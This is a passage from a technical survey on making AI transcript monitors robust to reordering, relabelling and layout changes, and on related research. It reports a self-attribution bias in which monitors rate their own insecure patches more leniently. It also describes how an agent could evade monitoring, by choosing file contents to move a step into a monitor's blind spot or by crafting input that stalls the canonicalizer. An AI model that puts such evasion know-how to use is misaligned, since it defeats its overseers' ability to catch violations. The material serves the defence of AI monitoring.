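The last column weakens the conclusion. On Persuade, the judges did slightly worse on identical text than on text with a new layout, so the low layout score isn't evidence that layout caused the errors. On HarmBench, they scored about 13 points lower on text with a new layout than on identical text, a difference of one or two cases per judge. The largest drop in the table is about 26 points, for paraphrased text on FORTRESS.

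These scores also aren't flip rates, because they count a judge as failing when it was wrong about the original text and stays wrong after the change, even though its verdict is consistent.

On Persuade, the average scoring error across the four judges was 0.8 points on the six-point scale for identical text and 1.3 points for the first layout change, which appears to be the one that alters blank lines. The other two layout changes produced errors of 0.5 and 0.7 points. Blank lines may therefore have had a real effect, but the judges were grading student writing, where paragraph breaks can count towards quality.

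Dev and colleagues also suggest that human errors such as typos are more likely to affect a judge's verdict than changes of meaning are. None of their layout tests introduces a typo, so this remains a conjecture.

Their agent transcripts came from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. The edits introduced violations in 16 transcripts and brought the agent into line with the rules in 16:

| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant transcripts passed |
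|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often disagreed with its score. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same overall accuracy, but one tends to miss violations and the other to raise false alarms. Each column covers 16 transcripts, so a few different cases could change the ranking. The results show how well the judges detect changes in conduct, but not whether they ignore changes in a transcript's layout.

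### When the monitor judges its own action

Authorship has the most thorough test of any change in this section. Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the same action, which changes the surrounding prompt and not the action itself:

- **Baseline.** The action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn.** The action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
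- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a more favourable rating in the second or third arrangement than in the baseline. The paper gives the number of models as ten, though its list has eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main tests covered four settings:

| Setting | What the model rated |
|---|---|
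| Code correctness | Patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems |
| Code risk | Patches in which the model had followed planted instructions to write insecure code |
| Email | An assistant's actions under pressure, including leaks of confidential documents |
| Computer use | 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails |

The code correctness test has an independent answer key, because each patch either passes or fails the software's tests. Khullar and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one. For a model's own patches, AUROC was 0.99 when they appeared in the user's turn, 0.92 in a previous turn of the model's own, and 0.89 in the same turn. The monitor therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in the first case, 8 in the second, and 11 in the third.

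The ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

The bias affected decisions that a company would care about. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that had followed the planted instructions. In the email setting, large falls in the risk rating were five to ten times as common as large rises. Jitter would produce both at similar rates, so it can't explain most of these changes. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

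#### Why stating the author has little effect

Khullar and colleagues tested for this bias by varying what the prompt said about who wrote the patch, while keeping the patch in the user's turn. A given monitor's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The ratings changed much more when the model rated its own patch in its own turn.

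So an auditor can't rule out the bias by replacing "you wrote this" with "another model wrote this". The auditor has to move the action between turns, and should use an action that the monitor's own model produced.

Developers can easily overlook the need to test a monitor on actions it wrote itself. When another model wrote the patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared in the monitor's own turn. A fixed collection of test examples will usually contain other models' work, so the monitor will look better than it does when it reviews its own, and the developer may set the alarm threshold in the wrong place.

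The paper is unclear about which monitors produced these AUROC scores. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but the accompanying figure shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. Part of the difference between self-written and other patches could therefore come from using two different monitors. In separate comparisons across many pairs of models, though, the bias was also strongest when a model rated its own output.

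The bias can appear even with fixed examples, as it did in the 200 computer-use scenarios, none of which the monitors had written. But on prepared essays about ethical questions, seven of ten models became harsher on average when the essay appeared to be their own.

The experiments were also simpler than most real monitoring. The coding tests involved one patch, not a long series of tool calls. They used problems that an older model had failed to solve, and the risk test included only patches in which the planted instructions had worked. The fivefold rise was therefore measured on insecure code and shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary reviews.

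Khullar and colleagues say the failure is relatively easy to avoid by copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation. Asking the agent a follow-up question takes less computation, because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text, but it produces the bias. The copy should still mark which messages came from the user, the agent and the tools.

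## Putting transcripts into a standard form before judging

If a monitor's verdict depends on the order of two look-ups, the most direct remedy is to let the monitor see only one order. A program converts every transcript to a standard form, one agreed version for all equivalent transcripts, and the monitor judges that version instead of the original. Write C(τ) for the standard form. If g is a harmless change and the converter works, then C(gτ) = C(τ), and so

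J(C(gτ)) = J(C(τ)).

The monitor receives the same text both times, so only jitter can make its verdicts differ. This holds for any monitor, however biased, as long as it gets no other information about the original transcript.

The first equation alone is not enough, because a converter that turned every transcript into a blank page would satisfy it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web, faced the same problem with datasets of linked statements. Its explainer, *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, requires two datasets to have the same standard form if and only if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other. For transcripts, "only if" means that a compliant run and a violation must never be converted to the same text.

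If the monitor identifies the faulty step, the converter should keep a table of each step's original position and each original name, so that the software can translate "step 4 of the standard form" into the matching step of the recorded transcript.

### From dependency graph to fixed text

The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Build the dependency graph, including the arrows that the policy requires.
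2. List the steps so that every arrow runs forwards.
3. Where several steps could come next, choose by content, for example alphabetically.
4. Replace names with numbered placeholders such as FILE_1.
5. Write everything out in one fixed layout.

The original payment transcript has five admissible orders, which differ only in where the calendar look-up appears. The converter can start with either "read calendar" or "read price list", and it picks "read calendar" because that comes first alphabetically. After that, the arrows allow only one order, so the converter turns all five orders into the same text.

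If the agent paid before the user approved, the arrow between those steps keeps the payment first in the standard form. If the designer forgot that arrow, alphabetical sorting would put "approve" before "pay", and the monitor would read a compliant run. A missing arrow in an invariance test only spoils the test, but in a converter it can hide a real violation from the live monitor.

The converter also has to remove timestamps unless the policy depends on them. If two parallel look-ups finish in a different order on another day, their timestamps will differ even after sorting.

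### Why order and names must be fixed together

Steps 3 and 4 interfere with each other. Suppose an agent reads two files and compares them:

1. Read `budget.txt`, which contains "€120".
2. Read `quote.txt`, which contains "€80".
3. Check that `quote.txt` is below `budget.txt`.

The two reads are independent, and the file names carry no evidence. A designer could number the names by first appearance and then sort the steps, or sort the steps by file name and then number the names. Each method fails on one of the changes it should absorb:

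| Version | Number the names first | Sort by file name first |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | FILE_1 is €120, FILE_2 is €80, check FILE_2 below FILE_1 | FILE_1 is €120, FILE_2 is €80, check FILE_2 below FILE_1 |
| Reads swapped | **FILE_1 is €80, FILE_2 is €120, check FILE_1 below FILE_2** | FILE_1 is €120, FILE_2 is €80, check FILE_2 below FILE_1 |
| `budget.txt` renamed `spending.txt` | FILE_1 is €120, FILE_2 is €80, check FILE_2 below FILE_1 | **FILE_1 is €80, FILE_2 is €120, check FILE_1 below FILE_2** |

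If the numbers come from the order, reordering changes the numbers. If the order comes from the names, renaming changes the order.

Hiding the names during sorting solves this case. The reads become "read [file]: €120" and "read [file]: €80". The first sorts ahead because 1 comes before 8, and the converter numbers the files afterwards, so all three versions give the same text. However, this fails if both files contain "€80" and the agent later deletes one and emails the other. With the names hidden, the two reads look identical, yet the final text depends on which the converter puts first. To tell the files apart, the converter has to use what happens to each one elsewhere in the transcript.

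For a short transcript, the converter can use brute force. It generates every admissible order, numbers the names by first appearance in each, and keeps the text that comes first alphabetically. Equivalent transcripts produce the same collection of texts, so they share the same first one. This is easy with 18 orders, but longer transcripts soon have too many to generate.

#### Canonical labelling

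Longer transcripts need a method from graph theory. The designer treats steps and names as points in a graph, with lines showing which other steps each step depends on and which names it uses. *Practical graph isomorphism, II* (McKay and Piperno, 2013) defines canonical labelling as renumbering the points so that graphs with the same structure become identical.

Longley (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, sets out a method of this kind for linked data, and it adapts easily to the two files:

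- For each file, collect every line that mentions it. Write "a" for that file and "z" for any other file, then sort the lines.
- If no other file has the same collection, give the file its number. Here one file has "read a: €80" and "delete a", while the other has "read a: €80" and "email a", so the tie is broken.
- If two files still match, follow their connections outwards through the other files until a difference appears.
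- If no difference ever appears, the choice doesn't matter, because both choices produce the same text.

McKay and Piperno describe the general procedure behind programs such as their own *nauty*. The program first gives points with the same content the same colour. It then splits each colour group by how many neighbours of each colour its members have, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a group still has several members, the program gives one of them its own colour and continues splitting. It does this for each member in turn, because picking one arbitrarily would let the original names or order affect the result. It then uses a fixed rule to choose among the resulting numberings. The program can skip branches it finds to be equivalent by symmetry to others, which makes the method usable in practice.

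Once every point has a canonical number, the converter can use those numbers to break ties in step 3. Numbering the placeholders by first appearance is then safe, because the order no longer depends on the original names.

No known method is fast on every graph. Longley notes that real data rarely, if ever, comes near the worst case, but that an attacker can construct data that takes an enormous amount of computing time. The standard therefore requires software to give up on such input. An agent that chooses its own file names and contents might be able to stall its monitor in the same way. If the converter gives up, the software should send the transcript to a human or have the monitor judge the original, and should never treat the run as cleared.

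The web standard treats data as a set, in which a repeated statement counts once, and this would be harmful for transcripts. Two identical payments of €80 total €160, so a transcript converter must keep both.

### Choosing a layout

Most agent software records tool calls in JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written in many ways. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single standard way. The scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the named fields of each record, and writes each number in one form, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It leaves lists in their original order, which matters for transcripts because a list of two file paths may give the source first and the destination second.

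Converting a transcript to a standard form can change large numbers. JSON software commonly stores numbers in a format that can't represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly. An account number just above that limit could have its last three digits changed from 993 to 992, and the monitor then couldn't detect that the money went to the wrong account. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

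They also admit that sorted fields are awkward to read. An address recorded as name, address, city, zip and state becomes address, city, name, state and zip. An unfamiliar layout may also be harder for the monitor to read, although nobody seems to have tested this. A designer can choose a more natural layout, because invariance only requires the converter to always use the same one.

### Giving actions uniform names

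Numbered placeholders work better for files than for tools, because the monitor can't tell from "TOOL_7" what the agent did. Another option is to label each action by its function. Canonical Procedural Actions, the annotation scheme by Li and colleagues, uses 24 such labels for retail customer service.

Each record contains a label, the agent's messages or calls that carried out the action, and any surrounding events that serve as evidence. The label depends on the action's immediate goal, its main output, the change it makes and its preconditions, not on tool names or wording. Changing an address and changing an order therefore both become `EXECUTE_AUTHORIZED_MUTATION`, even if the agent used different tools. The scheme keeps repeated actions as separate records.

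Li and colleagues built the labels over five rounds, each with 32 new transcripts. In a sixth round, two annotating runs used the finished list on another 32 transcripts, and their overlap was 0.982. A converter is useful only if it produces identical text each time. The 18 unmatched records were spread over 12 of the 32 transcripts, so converting the same transcript twice would have given different text in more than a third of cases.

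The two runs disagreed only on the agent's messages. They agreed on all 185 actions that began with a tool call, and a simple table of tool names reproduced those labels almost perfectly (an overlap of 0.997). A fixed table can therefore replace the model for labelling tool calls, without the risk that labels will change between runs.

The labels can also remove distinctions that a policy depends on. `SOLICIT_MUTATION_INPUT` covers both asking for a missing value and asking for permission, and only the second matters to the payment rule. Li and colleagues warn that the word "authorized" in the other label does not prove that the customer agreed, but a monitor might well treat it as proof. Agreement between runs cannot show that the labels are fine enough, since the overlap rose to 0.986 when Li and colleagues merged all 24 into one.

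The scheme has stated limits besides its lack of human labels. The software cut tool inputs and results to 110 characters before annotation, and 16 of the 26 tasks in the final round had already appeared during development. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether the scheme's labels help anyone find failures. A designer who uses these labels should keep the tools' own names alongside them.

### Small edits and fixed positions

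Even a perfect converter can make a monitor more sensitive to changes in content. When plain numbers are sorted, changing one slightly changes the sorted list only slightly, but when pairs are sorted, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose (1.00, 5) and (1.01, 9) are sorted by their first number. If 1.00 rises to 1.02, the pairs trade places, and the second numbers change from 5, 9 to 9, 5.

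Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for points with two or more coordinates, every rule for choosing a standard order sometimes gives a very different result after a tiny change in the input. A model that responds smoothly to its input may therefore respond abruptly when the input is first put into a standard order. They avoid this by averaging the model's outputs over several orders.

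The theorem is about numerical points, not text, but the same thing happens with transcripts. In the two-file example, changing "€80" to "€10" alters only one character, but "€10" sorts before "€120", so the two reads swap places, and FILE_1 and FILE_2 swap meanings in every later line.

Converting transcripts to a standard form complicates tests with planted faults, because inserting a fault before conversion may also rearrange the text around it. A change of verdict could then come from the fault or from the rearrangement. One way to separate the two effects is to insert the fault after conversion as well as before, and compare the verdicts. Monitors that read a run as it happens have a related problem, because the standard form may place a new step in the middle of text they have already processed.

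A fixed order also leaves position bias in place. Martin and Roger found that monitors were most likely to miss an attack in the middle of a very long transcript. If alphabetical sorting always puts a certain kind of call in the middle, the monitor will keep missing it there. The excess flip rate under reordering would fall to about zero, so the audit would look better even if the monitor caught no more violations. An agent that knew the sorting rule could choose its file contents to move a step to where the monitor is more likely to miss it. Before settling on a rule for ties, a designer should try several and compare how many planted violations the monitor catches under each.

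### When the converter loses the evidence

The most basic danger is that the converter leaves something out. If it drops the same field from every transcript, the monitor may look perfectly invariant because it can't react to a field it doesn't receive.

*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The program in the study, a renderer, turned recorded runs into text for a judge without reordering or relabelling anything. It copied the text of each message but omitted the separate field that holds tool calls. Agents often leave the message text empty when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged appeared blank. The other seven had some text but were also missing their tool calls.

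The 60 steps came from 30 transcripts, each supplying one faulty step and one earlier correct step. The pipeline was meant to measure whether judges flag a step more often when they can see what happened afterwards. For each step, each judge therefore read one version of the transcript that ended at that step and another that continued to the end of the run. A flag counted only if the judge gave it in both of two attempts.

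With the calls missing, later context gave the first judge, running on Claude Opus 5, 15 more flags on faulty steps (17 against 2) and 2 more on correct steps (2 against 0). The contrast was

(17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13.

After Xia and colleagues restored the calls, it was

(22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2.

The drop of 11 is 0.37 per transcript (95% interval 0.17 to 0.53). Most of the apparent effect of later context came from the blank steps. When the text ended at a blank step, this judge abstained in at least one of its two attempts, and the pipeline counted that as no flag. When the judge was given the rest of the run, it could often detect that something had gone wrong.

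The other four judges didn't show the same large contrast, but blank steps made their judgements worse too. The table shows flags before and after the restoration for the versions that end at the judged step. The last column is flags on faulty steps minus flags on correct ones.

| Judge's model | Faulty steps flagged (of 30) | Correct steps flagged (of 30) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 18 |
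| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 7 → 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −1 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 4 → 12 |

With the calls missing, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 faulty steps but also 23 correct ones, so the first count alone overstates how well it detected faults. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the prompts and other settings also differed.

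#### Why the checks passed

The pipeline compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The hashes matched, but a match only shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash. The text was already incomplete by then, so the check didn't detect the missing content.

For the new comparison, two separately written programs also checked the records and the rendered text against ten requirements, and both reported success. Xia and colleagues then broke the requirements on purpose. Both programs accepted a tool result with no matching call, because they checked that every call had a result but not that every result had a call. One program's hash check compared a text with itself, so it could never fail.

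The paper proposes four obligations for any software that prepares a judge's input:

1. **Required content survives rendering.** To test this, render a message whose text is empty and whose action exists only in the tool-call field, then compare the result with the source.
2. **The checkers cover their requirements.** Violate each requirement in turn and see whether the checker notices.
3. **A failed check stops later use.** Make a check fail, then try to continue as normal.
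4. **The judge reads exactly what the software last checked.** Change a file after the check and confirm that the system refuses it.

The pipeline violated all four. The last two violations occurred in constructed tests, where a stand-in program replaced the judge and read text from a failed build and a file that had changed after its check.

Xia and colleagues added three controls and tested them on 19 constructed faults. Stopping the pipeline after any failed check caught 11. Checking the files again before use caught 4 more, and requiring every tool result to have a matching call caught another 3. The controls stopped these 18 faults before the stand-in read anything. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

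That result comes from a single pipeline, which the researchers chose because they already knew about the missing calls. They also knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they developed the controls on the same 30 transcripts. One fault outside the 19, a change to line endings made before the files were copied for the judge, would still go undetected.

The same tests suit a standard-form converter, and the designer can add two more that need no model calls. The first is to convert every admissible reordering and renaming of a few transcripts and check that the outputs match byte for byte. The second is to rebuild a transcript from its standard form and the table of original names and positions. If a tool call, an amount or a second identical payment is missing from the rebuilt version, the converter has lost it.

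## Averaging over orders and building models that ignore order

A standard form leaves the monitor with whatever bias its one fixed order brings. Another remedy is to judge the transcript in every admissible order and average the scores. If O(τ) is the set of admissible orders of τ, including the recorded one, and |O(τ)| is their number, the averaged monitor is

J̄(τ) = (1 / |O(τ)|) × Σ J(σ),

where the sum runs over every order σ in O(τ).

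This monitor is exactly invariant under admissible reorderings. If g is such a reordering, τ and gτ have the same dependency graph and therefore the same admissible orders, so O(gτ) = O(τ). Both averages are taken over the same scores, so J̄(gτ) = J̄(τ) however biased J is. The software has to renumber the steps in each version, or the old numbers will still reveal the recorded order. The average can still vary between runs because of jitter, but the recorded order does not affect it.

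A file can have any number of harmless names, so averaging over all of them is impossible. A designer can instead replace names with the numbered placeholders of a standard form and average only over orders. If the monitor identifies a faulty step, the software should match each answer to the recorded step before taking a vote.

### Six orders and an alarm threshold

The payment transcript has six admissible orders if the log omits the meeting date and the policy requires the agent to read the price before asking for permission. They differ only in where the calendar look-up appears. Suppose the monitor gives them these suspicion scores and raises an alarm at 0.5 or above:

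| Place of the calendar look-up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

A monitor that reads only the recorded order raises an alarm in two of the six cases. Combining all six scores gives one verdict for all of them, but which verdict depends on the rule:

- The mean is 2.96 / 6 ≈ 0.493, so there is no alarm.
- The majority, four scores out of six, is below the threshold, so there is no alarm.
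- The maximum is 0.61, so there is an alarm.

All three rules are exactly invariant, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

Suppose the software instead averages the scores from four orders drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The expected result is still 0.493 for every version of the transcript, but the actual result varies from draw to draw. The six scores have a standard deviation of 0.066, so the standard error is 0.066 / √4 ≈ 0.033, about five times the gap between the mean and the threshold. About 40% of the possible draws raise an alarm.

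Two separate draws of four orders therefore give different verdicts about 48% of the time, compared with 44% for two single random orders. Averaging four orders has made this verdict slightly less stable because the scores now cluster more tightly around a value very close to the threshold. It would take about 265 random draws to land on the correct side 95% of the time, whereas six calls are enough to score every admissible order and get the exact average. When the admissible set is small, it is better to score every order in it than to sample from it.

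Partial averaging can be exactly invariant if the software picks the same four orders for all equivalent transcripts, for example by applying a fixed rule to the standard form. However, the verdict then depends on that rule, since only 6 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six orders raise an alarm.

Both problems appear in *Prism-1*, where Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study lists of answer options. Sorting the options alphabetically made a model's answers independent of the original order, but sorting them from Z to A instead changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of another's. When Teng and colleagues averaged over all rotations of each list, a single shuffle still changed 2.3% and 3.0% of answers. Four options have 24 orders but only four rotations, and a shuffle usually leads to a different set of four rotations.

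### Choosing a rule and paying for it

Taking the maximum score across orders suits a company that worries much more about missed violations than false alarms. If a monitor misses an attack in the middle of a very long transcript, as Martin and Roger's monitors often did, another admissible order might move the attack to where the monitor catches it. But a false alarm on any one order also becomes a false alarm for the whole transcript. If each order of an innocent transcript had an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, six orders would trigger at least one 26% of the time, and 18 orders 60% of the time. Real scores for the same transcript are correlated, so the true rates would be lower. The designer still has to set the threshold on the maximum score, and even then, agents that do many things in parallel will trigger more alarms because their transcripts have more admissible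 orders.

The mean and the majority don't have this drawback. The mean uses more of the information in the scores, while the majority is less sensitive to one extreme value. With either rule, the software should also store the spread of the scores, because a transcript that scores 0.42 in one order and 0.61 in another is a good candidate for human review.

The main obstacle is the number of calls to the monitor, since every order needs its own. If k steps have no arrows between them, they have k! orders, which is 120 for five look-ups and 3,628,800 for ten. A company could save money by averaging only in borderline cases, but the verdict can still depend on order if it uses the recorded order's score to identify them. Suppose the software scores the recorded order first, accepts a score below 0.45 or above 0.60 as final, and averages otherwise. With the calendar in fifth place, the transcript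 scores 0.61 and triggers an alarm at once, but it passes in every other order. Choosing the borderline cases by the score of the standard form restores invariance.

### What a few orders achieve

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured whether averaging over orders makes a judge agree better with people in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They reordered the list of possible scores in the rubric but did not change the text being judged, so their results concern the policy and not the transcript. Six open-weight models scored stories and summaries from 1 to 5, using ten "balanced" orders in which each score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position about 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite preference, choosing the first position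 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

The researchers then compared the average over the balanced orders with the average of ten readings in the usual order. Balanced orders gave a higher correlation with human scores in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and data set, by 0.018 to 0.083, and were never detectably worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps strongly biased judges. Most of the gains fit this conclusion, but three of the eight came from judges outside the group they call most biased, including GPT-OSS-120B, which showed the least bias of all.

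Several of their other results are useful to a designer:

- Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, so careful balancing isn't necessary.
- Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%. Reading the usual order ten times at temperature 0 gave only 8%.
- An instruction to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Adding a worked reference point at each end of the scale reduced it by about a third.
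- When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points. A monitor that checks for several kinds of misconduct in a single prompt may have the same problem.

The figures for three and five orders measure agreement with people over hundreds of texts. They don't show that three orders are enough to stabilise the verdict on any one text, and in the payment example even four orders aren't enough.

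### Where a language model stores order

The remaining methods change the model so that one call is enough. A language model splits its input into tokens, and each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens. Engineers call this mixing attention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to two parts of it, because the model's other operations treat a token in the same way wherever it appears:

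- The attention mask determines which tokens can pass information to which. In most language models, information flows only forwards. If the calendar look-up comes first, its content can influence how the model represents the price list, but the price list can't influence how the model represents the calendar.
- Position numbers record where each token is. The calendar entry might occupy positions 101 to 120 and the price list 121 to 140.

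Swapping the look-ups changes both the direction in which information flows between them and their position numbers. If a designer makes the attention mask and the position numbers independent of the order, the output can't depend on the order either.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Set-Based Prompting. Applied to the payment transcript, it would start both look-ups at position 101 and block attention between them. The words inside each look-up keep their order, and later text can draw on both. Attention sums the tokens' contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping the look-ups doesn't change the result.

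Shared position numbers must be combined with the right mask. *Set-LLM* (2025), which combines a similar layout with fine-tuning, gives a case where a model without the mask can't distinguish two different inputs. In a transcript, the two parallel entries might be "Ana approved" and "Ben paid". If both start at the same position and information flows freely between them, the model receives two names in one position and two verbs in the next. "Ben approved" and "Ana paid" would give it the same input.

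Blocking the flow also removes information, and the layout differs from anything in the model's training. On exam questions, Set-Based Prompting kept the accuracy of Llama 2 models within the range that ordinary reordering produced, but Llama 3's accuracy was as low as with the worst order. Teng and colleagues later found much lower accuracy with newer models. Gemma 4 12B scored 48.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 50.9% on tests where fine-tuned models reached almost 80%. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) therefore trains models on inputs in this layout.

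#### PINE and its successors

Wang and colleagues take a different approach with a method called PINE. It lets information flow both ways between documents and works out the position numbers from their content:

1. For each document, the model calculates how relevant every other document is, without using position numbers.
2. It treats the current document as the last in the list.
3. It places the others in order of relevance, with the most relevant closest.

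These steps do not use the original order. Wang and colleagues prove that the output does not depend on that order if every layer of the model works this way.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judges that choose the better of two answers. For Llama-3-70B, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.4% on the full test set and from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning problems. One of the nine models became slightly less accurate on the full set. With two answers, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary call, which is as long as judging both orders would take. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as an ordinary call. They had not optimised their code, so a faster version may be possible.

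Later methods build on the same idea. According to Teng and colleagues, RoToR (2025) also reassigns position numbers, and Set-Encoder (2025) uses a related design for ranking search results. They also say accuracy can still vary with the order under PINE and RoToR, though their comparison includes neither method. Such variation is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' proof. Rounding is one possible explanation, since a proof assumes exact arithmetic and software doesn't use it. A designer should run the reordering test on the finished monitor even if a theorem implies it must pass.

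### Prism-1

Teng and colleagues designed Prism-1 for models that pick one option from a list, such as the next tool an agent should call, without writing out any reasoning. It works as follows:

1. The question and its background form a shared context, which ends with a request to say whether the next candidate is correct.
2. Each option gets its own block. All blocks start at the same position, and information flows into them from the context but not from other blocks.
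3. At the end of each block, the software calculates a score, s(o) = log P(yes) − log P(no), where o is the option.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with P(o) = exp s(o) / Σ exp s(o′), where the sum runs over all the options.

Each option's score depends only on that option, so the order can't matter, and adding an option can't change the ratio between the probabilities of two others. Choice theorists call the second property Luce's choice axiom. Teng and colleagues prove that a rule which gives every option a nonzero probability can have both properties only if it has the form in step 4, with each score depending on one option alone.

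The table compares Prism-1 with other methods on five sets of questions with 2 to 20 options. Where there are two figures, the first is for Gemma 4 12B and the second for Qwen3-8B. The researchers used Set-Based Prompting without training and fine-tuned every other method on the same 9,100 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by one shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lettered list | 80.4%, 77.9% | 7.1%, 7.4% |
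| Average over rotations | 81.0%, 77.9% | 2.3%, 3.0% |
| Options sorted alphabetically | 81.1%, 78.7% | 0% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 48.1%, 50.9% | 0% |
| Set-LLM (re-implemented) | 75.5%, 72.1% | 0% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0% |

Prism-1 is about as accurate as the ordinary list, and it is 1.6 and 3.7 points ahead when only answers that are right both before and after a shuffle count. It needs fine-tuning, because the model answered only about 30% of the validation questions correctly without fine-tuning. On the one set that had no counterpart in the training data, Prism-1 fell 3.6 and 4.1 points behind the ordinary list.

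Another test shows that invariance to order does not protect against planted text. Teng and colleagues added an option that named a wrong answer as the correct one. Set-Based Prompting switched to that answer on 55% and 31% of questions and Set-LLM on 23% and 15%, but Prism-1 never did.

A transcript monitor wouldn't automatically get the same protection. Its options are "safe" and "unsafe", and the transcript is part of the shared context, so text planted there can still affect every score. Prism-1 would make the verdict independent of which label comes first, but the verdict could still depend on the order of the steps. Putting each step in its own block would remove that order, but a block recording an €800 payment would then not include the €80 approval.

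#### Should the parts exchange information?

The evidence conflicts on whether letting information flow between the options helps or hurts accuracy. When Teng and colleagues allowed it, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on Gemma and 2.9 on Qwen. But on Wang and colleagues' full test set, Llama-3-8B scored 66.7% with PINE, which allows two-way flow, and 61.7% with a method that blocks it.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. PINE's judge had to compare two answers, whereas most of Prism-1's options make sense on their own. Teng and colleagues say that Prism-1 is less suited to questions such as "which is the odd one out". Many violations in a transcript consist of a mismatch between two steps, so a monitor needs some exchange of information between steps.

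### Shuffled training and parallel layout compared

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, used the same questions to compare the effect of training with that of changing the layout. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters, far fewer than the models above, and picks an option without generating text. They listed the options of 951 questions in three to six orders and counted a question as unstable if the answer changed at least once. They then gave the model 12 options with identical descriptions, so that only position could affect the choice. The last column shows the probability of the most favoured position divided by that of the least favoured.

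| Version of Laya | Unstable questions | Mean accuracy | Bias with 12 identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned with a parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

The parallel layout starts every option at the same position and blocks information from flowing between them. It removed nearly all the instability, and accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of the model trained on shuffled options.

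Most of the improvement from shuffled training came from the new training data. The data alone reduced the share of unstable questions by 14.4 percentage points, and shuffling reduced it by another 4.2, which may overstate its effect. When Khan and L repeated the training with other random seeds, the share ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it, an average difference of 2.8 points. Teng and colleagues found that after three passes through shuffled training data, a new shuffle still changed about 6% of their models' answers.

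The test with identical options suggests that some bias can survive training and show up only when the content gives no clear answer. For a monitor, that would happen with ambiguous transcripts.

Khan and L also took a vote over all the orders of each question. This needed 4.1 times as much computation and raised the released model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the model mostly made the same mistakes in every order. The model was right on 41.6% of unstable questions, where its answer changed with the order, and on 78.6% of stable ones. This supports sending a person the transcripts whose scores vary widely between orders.

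A language model wrote and checked all the questions and answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. A second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the answers, depending on the set.

### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Training can also reward consistency directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt several times. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, form each group from several orders of the same question. They use both orders when a judge compares two answers and five of the 24 orders for an exam question with four options. The reward for each answer is

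r = r_pre + λ × r_con.

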